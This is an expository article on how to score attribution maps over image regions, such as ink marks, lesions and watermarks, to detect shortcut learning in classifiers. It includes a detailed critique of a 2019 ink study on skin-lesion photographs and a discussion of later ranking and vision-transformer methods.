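Ink ranks first by mean attribution, with three times the lesion's score, but the lesion ranks first by sum because it is four times as large. Only ink seems to matter by the top-pixel percentage, although the lesion gets half of all the attribution. All these figures are correct, so a report that ink "ranks first" is incomplete unless it names the score.

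The sum and the share come closest to measuring how much of the melanoma score goes to ink, provided the method has completeness. The mean can exaggerate the role of small regions. A one-pixel speck of ink with a score of 0.05 would have the highest mean in the picture but would add only 0.05 to a total of 0.85. Spreading the same total of 0.30 over 20 pixels of ink instead of 10 would also halve the mean but leave the sum unchanged.

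Resolution affects the mean in a similar way. Doubling the width and height of the photograph turns 100 pixels into 400. If the output stays the same and the method satisfies completeness, each pixel gets about a quarter of its former score, so the mean falls to about a quarter and the sum is unchanged. The share and the ratio don't change either, so they are safer for comparing networks that take images of different sizes.

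A region's share of the attribution is hard to interpret without knowing the region's size. Pahde and colleagues added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to melanoma images and trained a network on them. On average, 53% of the LRP score fell inside the circle's mask, and the best methods for correcting the network reduced this to 42%. If the mask covered half of the image, 53% would be only slightly more than expected from its area, but if it covered a tenth, the average score per pixel inside it would be more than five times the image average. The ratio accounts for size because it equals the region's share of the attribution divided by its share of the area. For ink in the example, that is 37.5% divided by 10%, or 3.75.

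A large share of attribution outside the lesion may be legitimate, because the surroundings can be informative. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly where the leaf beneath the insect also received attribution. The mask shows where the attribution falls, but someone has to decide whether the network should use that region.

The top-pixel percentage ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. If the ink pixels scored 0.011 instead of 0.03, they would still fill the top tenth, although ink's share of the total would drop from 37.5% to 18%. The percentage also depends on the cut-off. Ink makes up only 50% of the top 20 pixels, because the picture has just ten ink pixels. Pfau and colleagues counted the top 2% of pixels, so ink covering 1% of a photograph could never score above 50%. The "relevance rank accuracy" in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural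 Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) avoids this limit by counting as many top pixels as the mask contains.

Pfau and colleagues expected the choice between the mean and the top-pixel percentage to make little difference. In their ink study, they found that the two measures gave similar results for Grad-CAM but not for the competitive method, and they could not explain why.

### Positive and negative scores

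The example above has only positive scores, but gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP also produce negative ones, which mark pixels that lowered the output. Researchers who want to measure importance regardless of direction take absolute values, and the result depends on when they do this.

Hinns and Martens average the scores in a region and then take the absolute value, so opposite signs cancel. They want regions that push consistently in one direction to rank above regions with mixed signals. *Feature salience* first takes the absolute value of every pixel's score, separately for each colour, and then averages.

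In the next example, half of the ten ink pixels score 0.05 and the other half −0.03, and every lesion pixel scores 0.02.

| Region | Absolute value after averaging | Absolute value before averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Ink | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Lesion | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Ink scores half as much as the lesion under one rule and twice as much under the other. Averaging first estimates the region's net effect on the output. Taking absolute values first measures the amount of attribution regardless of sign, which includes noise. If a region has no real effect but its pixel scores fluctuate between −0.02 and 0.02, the signed average will be close to zero, and closer still in a large region, but the average of the absolute values will stay well above zero whatever the region's size.

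Colour creates the same problem within a single pixel. A colour photograph stores three values per pixel, so most methods give each pixel three scores. If these are 0.02 for red, −0.01 for green and −0.01 for blue, their sum is zero, but the average of their absolute values is about 0.013.

Taking absolute values of individual pixels also breaks completeness, because the scores then usually add up to more than the output. If the signs are kept, however, a region's share can exceed 100%. For example, if the scores sum to 0.30 for ink, 0.40 for the lesion and −0.60 for the skin, the total is 0.10 and ink's share is 300%. Using absolute values in both the numerator and the denominator keeps the share between 0 and 100%. For signed scores, a region's sum is easier to interpret than its share.

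Grad-CAM's last step removes negative values. *Grad-CAM* reports that leaving this step out increased the error in locating objects by 15.3%, so the step helps to find the object that supports a category. However, the step also prevents the map from showing that ink lowered a score, so the map cannot be used for Hesse and colleagues' check for encoded absences, which needs negative scores.

The sign of a score also depends on which output the map explains. Pfau and colleagues define completeness using the network's confidence in whichever category it predicts. Suppose ink always makes a network more likely to predict melanoma. In a photograph classified as melanoma, the ink gets a positive score. In one classified as a mole, the map explains the mole output, so the ink may get a negative score because it made that prediction less likely. Averaging the two scores could give zero. Explaining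 the melanoma output in every photograph avoids this.

### Combining images when some lack the region

The simplest way to score a dataset is to calculate a region score for each image and then average the scores. This gives every image the same weight, whereas pooling all the ink pixels gives more weight to images with more ink. If one photograph has 10 ink pixels at 0.03 and another has 90 at 0.01, the average of the two image means is 0.02, but the average over all 100 ink pixels is 0.012. The image average is usually more useful, since the classifier makes one decision per image.

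Images without ink have no ink score, so a dataset average commonly either leaves them out or counts them as zero. Hinns and Martens call the first method "relative aggregation" and the second "absolute aggregation", which has nothing to do with absolute values. Suppose ink appears in 20 of 100 images, with a mean score of 0.03 each time, and the lesion appears in all 100, with a mean score of 0.01.

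| Rule | Ink | Lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Average only where the region is present | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Count missing regions as zero | 20 × 0.03 / 100 = 0.006 | 0.01 |

Averaging only over images that contain ink measures how strongly the network responds to it. Averaging over all images, with those without ink counted as zero, measures how much ink contributes across the collection, so the result also depends on how common ink is. With this second average, the same network would score 0.03 on a collection in which every lesion was marked and 0.0003 on one in which 1% were. The average over inked images is better for finding a shortcut, although it is less stable because it uses fewer images.

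Entering a zero also treats the absence of ink as having no effect, which is wrong if the network has learned to respond to it.

Ranks need a separate rule for images that lack a region. Under absolute aggregation, Hinns and Martens rank a missing region one place below the last region in the image. Suppose ink ranks first in the 20 images that contain it, and the other 80 contain only lesion and skin. Ink gets rank 3 in those 80, so its average rank is (20 × 1 + 80 × 3) / 100 = 2.6. The lesion, second when ink is present and first otherwise, averages 1.2. The penalty grows with the number of named regions. If each of the 80 images had 11 other regions, missing ink would get rank 12 and its average rank would rise to 9.8, although the network's response to ink had not changed.

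Hinns and Martens use this rule because their significance test compares pairs of regions within each image, so every region needs a rank in every image. They warn that the rule favours regions that the segmentation model detects often and can obscure rare cases, so they also report the average rank over only the images that contain the region, and how many there are.

Software cannot distinguish a photograph without ink from one where the segmentation model missed the ink. If the model misses the ink in 10 of the 20 marked photographs, the score that counts missing regions as zero halves from 0.006 to 0.003. The average over photographs with detected ink stays at 0.03, provided the missed photographs resemble the others.

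### Putting images and models on the same scale

If a method lacks completeness, its scores may be larger in some images for reasons unrelated to ink. Pfau and colleagues recommend putting such scores on a common scale by normalising them, either within each image or across the dataset.

The share, ratio, top-pixel percentage and rank already normalise within the image. Multiplying every pixel score by ten changes the sum and the mean but not these four. This normalisation also removes differences that may matter. An image with a total attribution of 0.08 counts as much as one with a total of 0.80, even if the method has completeness and the smaller total means that the network barely responded.

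Shares can be unstable when totals are small. Suppose ink gets 0.30 of a total attribution of 0.80 in one photograph and 0.009 of 0.010 in another. The shares are 37.5% and 90%, which average about 64%. Adding up the ink scores and the totals before dividing gives 0.309 out of 0.810, or 38%. Publishing both figures shows whether a few images with very little attribution strongly affect the average.

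To normalise across a dataset, Pfau and colleagues used z-scores. They took the mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of spread) of all pixel scores in all images, and converted each ink score s to

z = (s − μ) / σ

A z-score of 2 means that the ink's score is two standard deviations above the average pixel's. Converting to z-scores removes differences in scale, so if one network's maps have exactly twice the values of another's, their z-scores are the same.

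It can also hide real differences, because ink itself contributes to μ and σ. In the photograph of 100 pixels, μ is 0.008, σ is about 0.0082, and ink has a z-score of 2.7. If each ink pixel's attribution doubled to 0.06 and nothing else changed, the z-score would rise only to 2.9, while ink's share of the total would rise from 37.5% to 55%. When ink covers a tenth of the pixels, its z-score can't exceed 3, however high its attribution. The limit is about 10 when ink covers 1% of the pixels, so the problem is smaller for rare or thin markings.

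Pfau and colleagues concluded that each network needs its own normalisation after comparing two networks trained on different selections of their ink data. The networks' distributions of confidence did not differ significantly (P = 0.67), but their distributions of total attribution per image did (P < 0.0001). If the scores had added up to the confidence, similar confidences should have produced similar totals.

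One possible reason is that the maps explain logits, and two networks with the same confidence can have different logits. A network with logits of 2 for melanoma and 1 for mole has a melanoma confidence of 73%, and so does a network with logits of 12 and 11, because confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits. If a method's scores add up to the melanoma logit, an ink sum of 1 would be half of the total in the first network and a twelfth in the second. Explaining the difference between the melanoma and mole logits removes this ambiguity, since that difference is 1 in both networks.

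### Medians and intervals

Averages can give a misleading picture of a typical image. If 18 of 20 inked photographs have an ink score of 0.01 and the other two have a score of 0.21, the mean is 0.03, but no photograph has a score near that. The median, the middle value when the scores are in order, is 0.01 and describes the usual case better, while the mean reflects the two photographs in which ink may have decided the diagnosis. A person should inspect those two, so it helps to publish both the mean and the median or plot all the scores.

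*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* gives the mean, standard deviation and median for each method. In one of its tests, LRP had a mean relevance rank accuracy of 0.72, a standard deviation of 0.15 and a median of 0.75. Integrated gradients had 0.53, 0.18 and 0.55. Both means are slightly below the medians, which suggests that some images had unusually low scores.

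The median is a poor choice when a region missing from an image counts as zero. If ink appears in fewer than half of the images, its median score is zero regardless of how the network responds to it.

A dataset score also needs an interval that shows how much the score might have changed with a different sample of images. The bootstrap is one standard way to calculate it. For the 20 inked photographs, a program draws 20 at random, returning each one after drawing it, so some photographs appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the mean ink score, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval here runs from 0.01 to 0.06. It is wide because the mean depends strongly on the two high-scoring photographs.

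The program should draw whole photographs, because pixels from the same photograph are not independent. Suppose each of the 20 photographs has 1,000 ink pixels, all with that photograph's score. Treating the pixels as 20,000 separate observations would give an interval of about 0.029 to 0.031, which is far too narrow. If several photographs come from the same patient, the program should draw patients instead.

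To compare two regions or two networks on the same photographs, the program should calculate the difference within each random draw. Photographs that raise both scores then affect the difference less, so its interval is often narrower than separate intervals would suggest. If images without ink score zero, the program has to draw from all the images, because the proportion with ink is part of what it is estimating.

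These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of images. Retraining the same network from different random starting weights can also change its attribution maps, and resampling images doesn't measure that variation. *Feature salience* averaged its watermark scores over five networks that differed only in their starting weights. An ink study could also publish each network's score separately to show how much the result varies between training runs.

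## The 2019 ink study

Pfau and colleagues averaged region scores over a whole dataset and called the result "global saliency". They wanted to compare how much different networks rely on the same artefact, and they tried the method on ink in photographs of skin lesions.

Parts of the method already existed. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) measured how much a classifier used an object's surroundings by dividing the average LRP score outside the box around the object by the average inside it. One of their classifiers, an older type that is not a deep neural network, recognised horses largely from a copyright tag in the corner of the pictures. A few months before the ink study, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects into pictures and averaged the attribution inside each object's outline, and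 then over all correctly classified pictures. They designed the pictures so that they knew in advance which of two networks relied more on the object.

Pfau and colleagues applied the same kind of average to real medical photographs, where nobody knew how much a network used the ink, so they needed separate evidence that the scores reflected that use. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had recently found that some attribution methods produce maps that do not depend on the trained network or its training data. In response, Pfau and colleagues proposed a bias test, which checks whether ink scores follow the association between ink and diagnosis in the training data, and an error test, which checks whether ink scores predict wrong answers.

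### Seven diagnoses and four training sets

The team gathered 12,563 clinical photographs (close-ups taken without a dermoscope) from three existing collections and their own institution. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed every diagnosis. The team counted a photograph as inked if a segmentation model labelled more than 100 of its pixels as ink. By this rule, 8,319 photographs (66%) had ink.

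The second column of the table gives the share of photographs in each class that contain ink. The last two columns give the probability of each diagnosis with and without ink, calculated from these shares by assuming that all seven classes are equally common. They were equally common in training because the team repeated images from the rarer classes.

| Diagnosis | Photographs with ink | Probability if there is ink | Probability if there is no ink |
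|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 58% | 13% | 17% |
| Mole (nevus) | 48% | 11% | 21% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 74% | 17% | 10% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 68% | 15% | 13% |
| Actinic keratosis (a precancerous scaly patch) | 76% | 17% | 10% |
| Seborrheic keratosis (a harmless, wart-like growth) | 58% | 13% | 17% |
| Other | 66% | 15% | 13% |

Ink was weak evidence against melanoma in this collection. A network that used only the presence of ink would have given inked images lower melanoma scores, the opposite of what Winkler and colleagues found in the commercial classifier.

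Pfau and colleagues prepared four training sets to separate the ways in which ink could carry information.

| Training set | Contents | Ink in each class | What ink could reveal about the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The collection as it was | 48% to 76% | Its presence and its appearance |
| Unbiased | Inked photographs and half as many uninked ones | 66% | Its appearance only |
| Ink-only | The 8,319 inked photographs | 100% | Its appearance only |
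| Ablated | The same 8,319, with everything except ink blanked out | 100% | Its appearance, with no lesion to help |

To make the unbiased set, they kept all the inked photographs in each class and added half as many uninked ones, chosen at random. Out of every 100 photographs of moles, for example, they would keep the 48 with ink and add 24 of the 52 without. Two-thirds of every class then has ink, so knowing that a photograph has ink no longer changes the probability of any diagnosis.

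This recipe does not quite fit the published percentages. Of every 100 actinic keratoses, 76 have ink, so the recipe needs 38 without ink, but there are only 24. Both carcinoma classes also have too few without ink. The team must have dropped some inked photographs or repeated some uninked ones, but they do not say which.

All the classifiers were DenseNet-121 networks, a standard convolutional design, pretrained to classify everyday photographs. The team held back 10% of the collection for validation and checked that the networks performed about equally well, since a difference in ink scores would be harder to interpret if one network were worse. They calculated an AUROC for each diagnosis against all the others and averaged the seven values.

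| Validation photographs | Baseline network | Unbiased network | Ink-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ink | 0.744 | 0.746 | 0.755 |
| Without ink | 0.773 | 0.744 | 0.763 |
| All | 0.757 | 0.746 | 0.753 |

The baseline network scored 0.029 lower on inked photographs than on uninked ones. The unbiased network, trained on rebalanced data, showed almost no gap, but only because it did worse than the baseline on uninked photographs. It was hardly better on inked ones (0.746 against 0.744). Rebalancing may have hurt its performance on uninked photographs by removing many of them from its training data, including more than half of the uninked moles.

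The ink-only network outperformed the unbiased one on uninked photographs, although its training set contained none. The differences between the networks may all be due to chance, since only about 430 validation photographs lacked ink and the team gives no confidence intervals. The table supports the claim that the three networks were about equally accurate, but its figures are too imprecise to show how ink affected them.

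### Whether ink scores follow the training data

If ink helps a network tell diagnoses apart, the network may give ink more attribution for some diagnoses than for others. For each network, Pfau and colleagues averaged the ink scores within each class and calculated the variance of the seven averages. They expected the variance to be larger for the baseline network than for the unbiased and ink-only networks, which could learn nothing from the presence of ink.

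The 2019 study first converted the scores to z-scores because the unbiased and ink-only networks differed in attribution per image under the competitive method, although not detectably in confidence. Both comparisons used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two networks image by image to test whether one tends to give higher values (W = 59,967 for attribution and 183,745 for confidence). Even with completeness, similar confidence would guarantee only similar total attribution over the whole image. Two networks with equal totals can still place different amounts on the ink, and global saliency is meant to find that difference.

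After normalisation, the baseline network's class averages varied more than those of the other two networks, although the "Other" class did not fit this pattern with the competitive method. The variance was 0.007 for the baseline network and 0.003 for the unbiased one. These correspond to standard deviations of about 0.08 and 0.05, on a scale where individual pixel scores have a standard deviation of 1.

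This reduction was not statistically significant. Levene's test, which checks whether two groups of values are equally spread out, gave W = 1.04 and P = 0.33, so a difference at least this large would occur about one time in three if rebalancing had no effect. The P-value is based on seven averages per network, and with so few values the test can detect only very large changes. An F test, another standard way to compare variances, would reach P = 0.05 only if one variance were nearly six times the other, and here it was 2.3 times as large. The bias test therefore does not establish that rebalancing worked, but it also gives little reason to think it failed.

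The team reports no repeated training runs for the three networks, so it is also uncertain how much retraining would change the results. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights and the random choices during training. In the gradient maps, the variation between copies was about 70% larger than the average map they shared. Grad-CAM maps from a late layer varied less, but still enough to affect which parts of an image seemed important.

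*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found high agreement between the Grad-CAM maps of ten networks of the same design. Achara and colleagues accept that maps vary between training runs, but their correlations between region rankings stayed stable. The ink study's Grad-CAM results are therefore probably more reliable than those from the competitive method, which uses pixel gradients directly. Training each network several times would show whether a change from 0.007 to 0.003 exceeds the usual variation between runs.

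A variance also doesn't show which diagnoses scored higher. In the baseline network, melanoma had higher ink scores than most other classes, and moles and seborrheic keratosis possibly did too. Ink was least common in images of these three diagnoses. If the network had learned to treat ink as a sign of the diagnoses it usually accompanies, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis should have scored highest. So even if the larger spread is real, the scores don't follow the pattern that the training data would lead a network to learn.

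### Whether ink scores predict errors

For the error test, Pfau and colleagues sorted the validation photographs by ink score. They calculated accuracy for the 10% with the lowest scores, then raised the limit step by step until every photograph was included. If attribution on ink is a warning sign of errors, accuracy should fall as photographs with higher scores are added. The team trained the network for this test on an expanded baseline set with 8,000 more recent photographs, and repeated the procedure over three splits of the data.

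They summarised each curve with Kendall's tau, which is the share of all pairs of points in which accuracy rises minus the share in which it falls. It is 1 if accuracy always rises and −1 if it always falls.

| True diagnosis | Kendall's tau | P-value | Accuracy as higher ink scores enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma or seborrheic keratosis | 0.806 | < 0.0001 | Rises |
| All others | −0.889 | < 0.0001 | Falls |

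According to Pfau and colleagues, the signs differ because the network treats ink as evidence for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis. Suppose a lesion without ink gets a logit of 1.5 for melanoma and 2 for basal cell carcinoma, so the network predicts carcinoma. If ink adds 1 to the melanoma logit, the prediction changes to melanoma. This corrects the prediction if the lesion is a melanoma but makes it wrong if the lesion is a carcinoma, so the same reliance on ink improves accuracy in one group and reduces it in the other.

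Because of this reversal, ink scores are of limited use as a warning in a clinic. A doctor who distrusted every prediction with a high ink score would reject many correct diagnoses of melanoma. The doctor could not apply the rule only to lesions that are not melanoma, because that would require already knowing the diagnosis.

The reversal might also arise because attribution maps usually explain whichever diagnosis the network predicts. Suppose that maps for the melanoma output always place more attribution on dark lines than maps for other outputs do, even in photographs where the ink did not change the prediction. Every photograph classified as melanoma would then have a high ink score. High scores would therefore accompany correct predictions among true melanomas and errors among other lesions, which is the pattern the team observed, even if ink had caused none of the errors. Explaining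 the melanoma output in every photograph would remove this link between the predicted diagnosis and the ink score.

The P-values are also too small. The usual P-value for Kendall's tau assumes that the points are independent, but each point on the curve includes all the photographs from the point before. Suppose there are ten equal groups of photographs, in order of ink score, with an accuracy of 60% in the first group and 50% in each of the others. As the groups are added one by one, accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, 53.3%, 52.5% and eventually 51%. Because it falls at every step, tau is −1, even though accuracy is the same in nine of the ten groups. Tau also does not measure the size of the fall.

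A permutation test avoids the false assumption of independence. It shuffles the ink scores among the photographs, recalculates the curve and its tau, and repeats this many times to find how often chance produces a value as extreme as the observed one. Members of the same group recommended this test for Kendall's tau two years later in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a different way to measure reliance. The 2019 curves may well pass such a test, but the published P-values do not show whether they would.

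### Results that changed with the scoring method

The study used two attribution methods, Grad-CAM and competitive gradient times input, and two region scores, the mean per pixel and the percentage of the top 2% of pixels that lie on ink. The table gives the outcome of both tests for each combination of method and score. For this comparison, the team ran the error test on the original baseline set with a single split and did not separate the diagnoses.

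| Attribution method | Region score | Do ink scores follow the bias in the data? | Does accuracy fall as higher ink scores enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Mean | Yes, except for "Other" | No |
| Competitive | Top-pixel percentage | No | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Mean | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Top-pixel percentage | Yes | No |

Only Grad-CAM with the mean passed both tests. This fits poorly with the theory behind the method. Pfau and colleagues had presented the competitive method as the one whose scores could be averaged across images because it approximately satisfies completeness, a property Grad-CAM lacks altogether.

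The team ranked the four combinations by the area under the accuracy curve. All the curves end at the network's accuracy on the whole validation set, so the area is larger when the errors are concentrated among photographs with high ink scores. The competitive method with the top-pixel percentage had the largest area. In the bias test, however, this combination gave the baseline network about as much attribution on ink as the other two networks. A researcher who chose the combination that best predicted errors would therefore have chosen one that did not show the difference between the training sets.

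The study's main text states that the relationship between ink scores and accuracy holds across attribution methods and region scores, citing these curves. Two of the four curves do not fall, so they do not support the statement as written. They don't refute it either, because melanoma and seborrheic keratosis were pooled with the other diagnoses and their opposite trends could have cancelled out. Separate curves for the two groups, under all four combinations, would have shown whether the statement is correct.

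### Blanking out everything except the ink

Neither test changed the photographs. As an independent check, Pfau and colleagues replaced every pixel outside the ink mask in inked validation photographs with the photograph's average colour, which removed the lesion and left only the ink. The baseline network kept its original prediction for 52% of these images. The unbiased network changed its prediction to "Other" for 79%. Pfau and colleagues regard "Other" as a refusal to diagnose, which is the better response to an image without a lesion.

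The two percentages measure different things, but they can be compared indirectly. If the baseline network kept 52% of its predictions, it changed at most 48% to "Other", well below the unbiased network's 79%. This difference in behaviour on the blanked images is the study's clearest sign that rebalancing changed more than the attribution maps. The team notes that bias may have remained in the unbiased network but no longer appeared in the maps, so evidence that didn't depend on the maps was valuable.

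It is less certain whether ink explains the difference. In training, "Other" was a category of less common diagnoses, and its photographs all showed lesions, so neither network had learned to use it for pictures without one. Blanked images also look unlike anything in the baseline or unbiased training sets. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that covering even a small part of a photograph can make convolutional networks misclassify it, apparently because they respond to the pattern of blank areas. The unbiased network may have predicted "Other" because most of the image was a flat colour.

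The baseline network's unchanged predictions are open to a similar doubt, because the fill colour retains some information about the original photograph. Blanking out the ink as well would test both explanations. If the networks made the same predictions for a plain rectangle of the average colour, the ink could not be causing them.

The ablated training set tests whether the look of the ink reveals the diagnosis. Doctors might, for example, draw thicker lines or larger circles around certain lesions. A network trained and tested on ink alone reached an accuracy of 28%, no better than always predicting the most common class. Pfau and colleagues concluded that variation in the ink's appearance does not contribute to the bias.

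The result makes it unlikely that the ink's appearance is a strong cue. But training had balanced the classes, and guessing evenly among seven classes gives only 14% accuracy, so the network's 28% could include some real information. An AUROC close to 0.5 would have been stronger evidence, but the study does not report an AUROC for this network. Ink could also matter in combination with the lesion, for example through its distance from the lesion's edge, and blanking removes that information.

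A lesion's surroundings can be informative even though the ink-only pictures failed. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020) describes networks that learned from dermoscopic images with a black box over the lesion, hiding at least 70% of the picture. The networks still reached an AUROC of 0.711, which dropped to 0.598 when the researchers also replaced the visible background with the average training image. The researchers labelled seven kinds of artefact by hand, including ink, and found only modest correlations with the diagnosis. They think it more likely that networks use subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see. A low ink score would not rule out reliance on such cues, and no one can draw a mask around them to test for it.

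### Why ink might count towards melanoma

Pfau and colleagues considered three explanations for the bias: ink is more common with some diagnoses than with others, ink marks vary in appearance, or ink looks like the lesions themselves. They concluded that differences in how common ink is appear to drive the bias, but added that global saliency might be more sensitive to this cause than to the other two. They suggested that melanoma and seborrheic keratosis stood out because ink resembles skin pigment, an idea they reached by elimination and left for future experiments to confirm.

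Ink's resemblance to dark pigment fits the direction of the effect better than the frequency of ink in each class does. In the original collection, images with ink were slightly less likely to show melanoma, so a network that learned from the frequencies alone would not treat ink as evidence of melanoma, but one that mistook dark lines for dark pigment would. The frequencies may have differed in the expanded set used for the error test, for which the team gives no breakdown. Resemblance alone would not explain a fall in variance after rebalancing, because the ink looks the same in both training sets. But that fall could easily be chance, so the attribution scores are compatible with resemblance as the only cause. The different responses to blanked images are the main reason to think the frequencies mattered too.

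The segmentation model may also have mistaken some dark pigment for ink. If so, part of the "ink" score for melanomas, moles and seborrheic keratoses, the classes where high scores appeared, would really belong to the lesion. The team had no hand-drawn masks to measure such errors against. The hand-drawn ink masks of Wegley and colleagues came later and cover dermoscopic images, not clinical photographs.

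Adding the same ink to photographs of different lesions would test the resemblance directly. The melanoma score should rise more for pigment-coloured ink than for bright green or red. The group used this kind of comparison in a 2021 paper, arguing that measuring how much a network relies on a feature requires two copies of each image, one with the feature and one without. In one experiment, the team trained a network on microscope images of lymph nodes after raising the contrast of the cancerous tissue, then changed the contrast of test images by 3% and recorded how the predictions changed. A new score based on the network's internal activations ranked the images in nearly the same order as these changes did (Kendall's tau = 0.85). An established score of the same type did no better than chance (tau = −0.09).

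## Comparing the score with other regions and other models

Hinns and Martens argue that a region score means little by itself, because its value depends on the attribution method, the dataset and the model. If ink has a global saliency of 15, readers can tell whether that is high only by comparing it with another score, such as the lesion's score or the score for the same ink in a different version of the network.

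Completeness partly answers this objection because it puts a region's sum in the units of the network's output. But it doesn't show how much attribution ink would get in a network that had learned nothing from ink. That amount may not be zero, because dark lines can disturb a network that never saw ink in training, and some attribution methods respond to sharp edges. The objection is also weaker against the 2019 ink study than against a single score, because Pfau and colleagues compared seven diagnoses and three training sets. However, they scored only the ink, so they could not tell whether it mattered more than the lesion.

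| Ink score compared with | What stays the same | What a difference may mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lesion's score | Network, photographs, attribution method | One region matters more than the other | The method may favour thin or high-contrast regions |
| Ink scores for other diagnoses | Network, attribution method | Ink matters more for some diagnoses | The ink itself may look different |
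| The ink score from a reference model | Photographs, masks, attribution method | The training data changed the response to ink | Someone has to train a comparable network |

It helps to compare regions and models together. If a network's mean attribution is 0.03 for ink and 0.01 for the lesion, ink seems three times as important per pixel. But if the same regions score 0.028 and 0.01 in a reference model, ink gets nearly as much attribution there without being a shortcut, perhaps because of its edges. If they score 0.005 and 0.01 instead, the training data are a more likely cause of the first network's high ink score. Comparing the ratios (3 against 2.8 or 0.5) also removes any difference in the overall scale of the two networks' scores.

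### Ranking named segments

Hinns and Martens compare many regions at once in what they call Segment Attribution Tables. They build a table in five steps:

1. An attribution method scores every pixel in an image.
2. A segmentation model draws a mask for each name on a list, such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark".
3. Software averages the scores inside each mask, takes the absolute value and ranks the segments, with 1 for the highest.
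4. It repeats this for every image and averages each segment's scores or ranks.
5. Statistical tests check which segments differ by more than chance would explain.

In the fifth step, the researchers compare each pair of segments image by image with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Twelve segments form 66 pairs, so about three pairs would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no segments differed. The Holm correction guards against this by requiring the smallest P-value to be below 0.05/66, the next below 0.05/65, and so on until one fails.

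Hinns and Martens tried this on a standard network with 100 photographs of Chihuahuas. The dog's eyes ranked highest, followed by other parts of the face, and the ears and head did not differ significantly. Six attribution methods gave similar rankings. Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement can mislead, because their rule for missing segments favours parts that the segmentation model finds often, whatever the attribution method.

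They also criticise global saliency for measuring only a region that someone already suspects. Their experiments only partly avoid this problem. ChatGPT proposed twelve parts for each category, and the researchers edited the lists to keep parts that the segmentation model could detect. In their watermark experiment, they added "watermark" to the list. The segmentation model can also choose segments without a list, but it still has to find and name the artefact before it can appear in the table.

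### Rock walls, water and watermarks

The Biased Action Recognition dataset contains photographs of six activities, each tied to one setting in the training images. Climbers are on rock walls, divers are underwater, and people fishing are beside or on the water. The test images show the same activities in other settings. Hinns and Martens trained one network on the original training images. They trained a second network of the same design after adding some of the test images to the training set, which weakened the link between activity and setting.

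They compared the segments for climbing, diving and fishing. For all three activities, the person was more important in the less biased network, and rock, water and sea were generally less important. Yet the person was the top segment in only one of the six combinations of network and activity. The person's score in the less biased network was still fairly low for diving and fishing, which is plausible because most of that network's training images kept the original settings.

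Rock's score fell in the second network, which suggests that the training data contributed to its high score in the first. Without the second network, that high score could simply mean that rock fills much of the picture with strong texture. However, the second network's training also included random cropping and flipping, which could have changed its attribution maps. The researchers plotted mean attribution, whose scale can differ between networks, so changes in the order of the segments are safer evidence than changes in their scores.

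The watermark experiment controlled the shortcut more tightly. Hinns and Martens took photographs of horses and zebras and put a watermark, with varying text but a fixed colour and size, in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. They trained a network for each of several proportions of watermarked zebras, then tested every network on clean images and on a version in which all the zebras had watermarks. For one watermarked set, the mean attribution, averaged over images, was 0.0135 for the watermark, 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves.

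The watermark clearly rose in the rankings once it appeared in about 15% of the zebra training images, but accuracy stayed fairly stable until the proportion passed 25%. Between these proportions, the tables showed the shortcut while ordinary test results still looked normal. This range is realistic, since about 20% of the horse pictures in one widely used collection carried the copyright tag that an earlier classifier had learned to recognise.

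Above 25%, the difference in accuracy between watermarked and clean images became the more sensitive measure. It grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points, while the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5. At 50 points, the network classified every picture with a watermark as a zebra and every picture without one as a horse. A rank cannot improve beyond 1, so it is a poor measure of how severe a strong shortcut has become. At lower proportions, the eyes also kept a high rank, which suggests that the networks learned real features of zebras alongside the watermark.

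The result shows that ranks can be more sensitive than accuracy, which changes only when a prediction changes category. It does not show that ranks are more sensitive than an editing test. The researchers had every test image with and without the watermark, so they could also have measured how much the watermark raised each zebra score. That might have revealed the dependence at 15% or earlier.

### Object and background in vision transformers

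A simpler comparison needs only a box around the object. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) developed one for vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and process each as a unit called a token. The networks they tested cut each image into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide.

The method removes one token at a time and measures the fall in the network's confidence in the correct category:

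influence of token k = confidence with all tokens − confidence without token k

A vision transformer can leave out a patch and process the remaining tokens, whereas a convolutional network needs a flat colour or other filler in the patch's place.

Kang and colleagues then compare the tokens outside the object's box with those inside it. Their average index divides the mean influence of the tokens outside by the mean influence of those inside, and their maximum index uses the highest influence in each group instead of the mean. They treat a value above 1 as a sign that the network relies more on the surroundings than on the object.

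They applied both indices to three networks with the same design. One was trained on labelled images, while the other two, DINO and MAE, were first trained on unlabelled images. MAE's training involved reconstructing hidden parts of images. In the table, "correct" means all three networks classified the image correctly, and "misclassified" means at least one did not.

| Training method | Average index, correct | Average index, misclassified | Maximum index, correct | Maximum index, misclassified |
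|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| DINO | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| MAE | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

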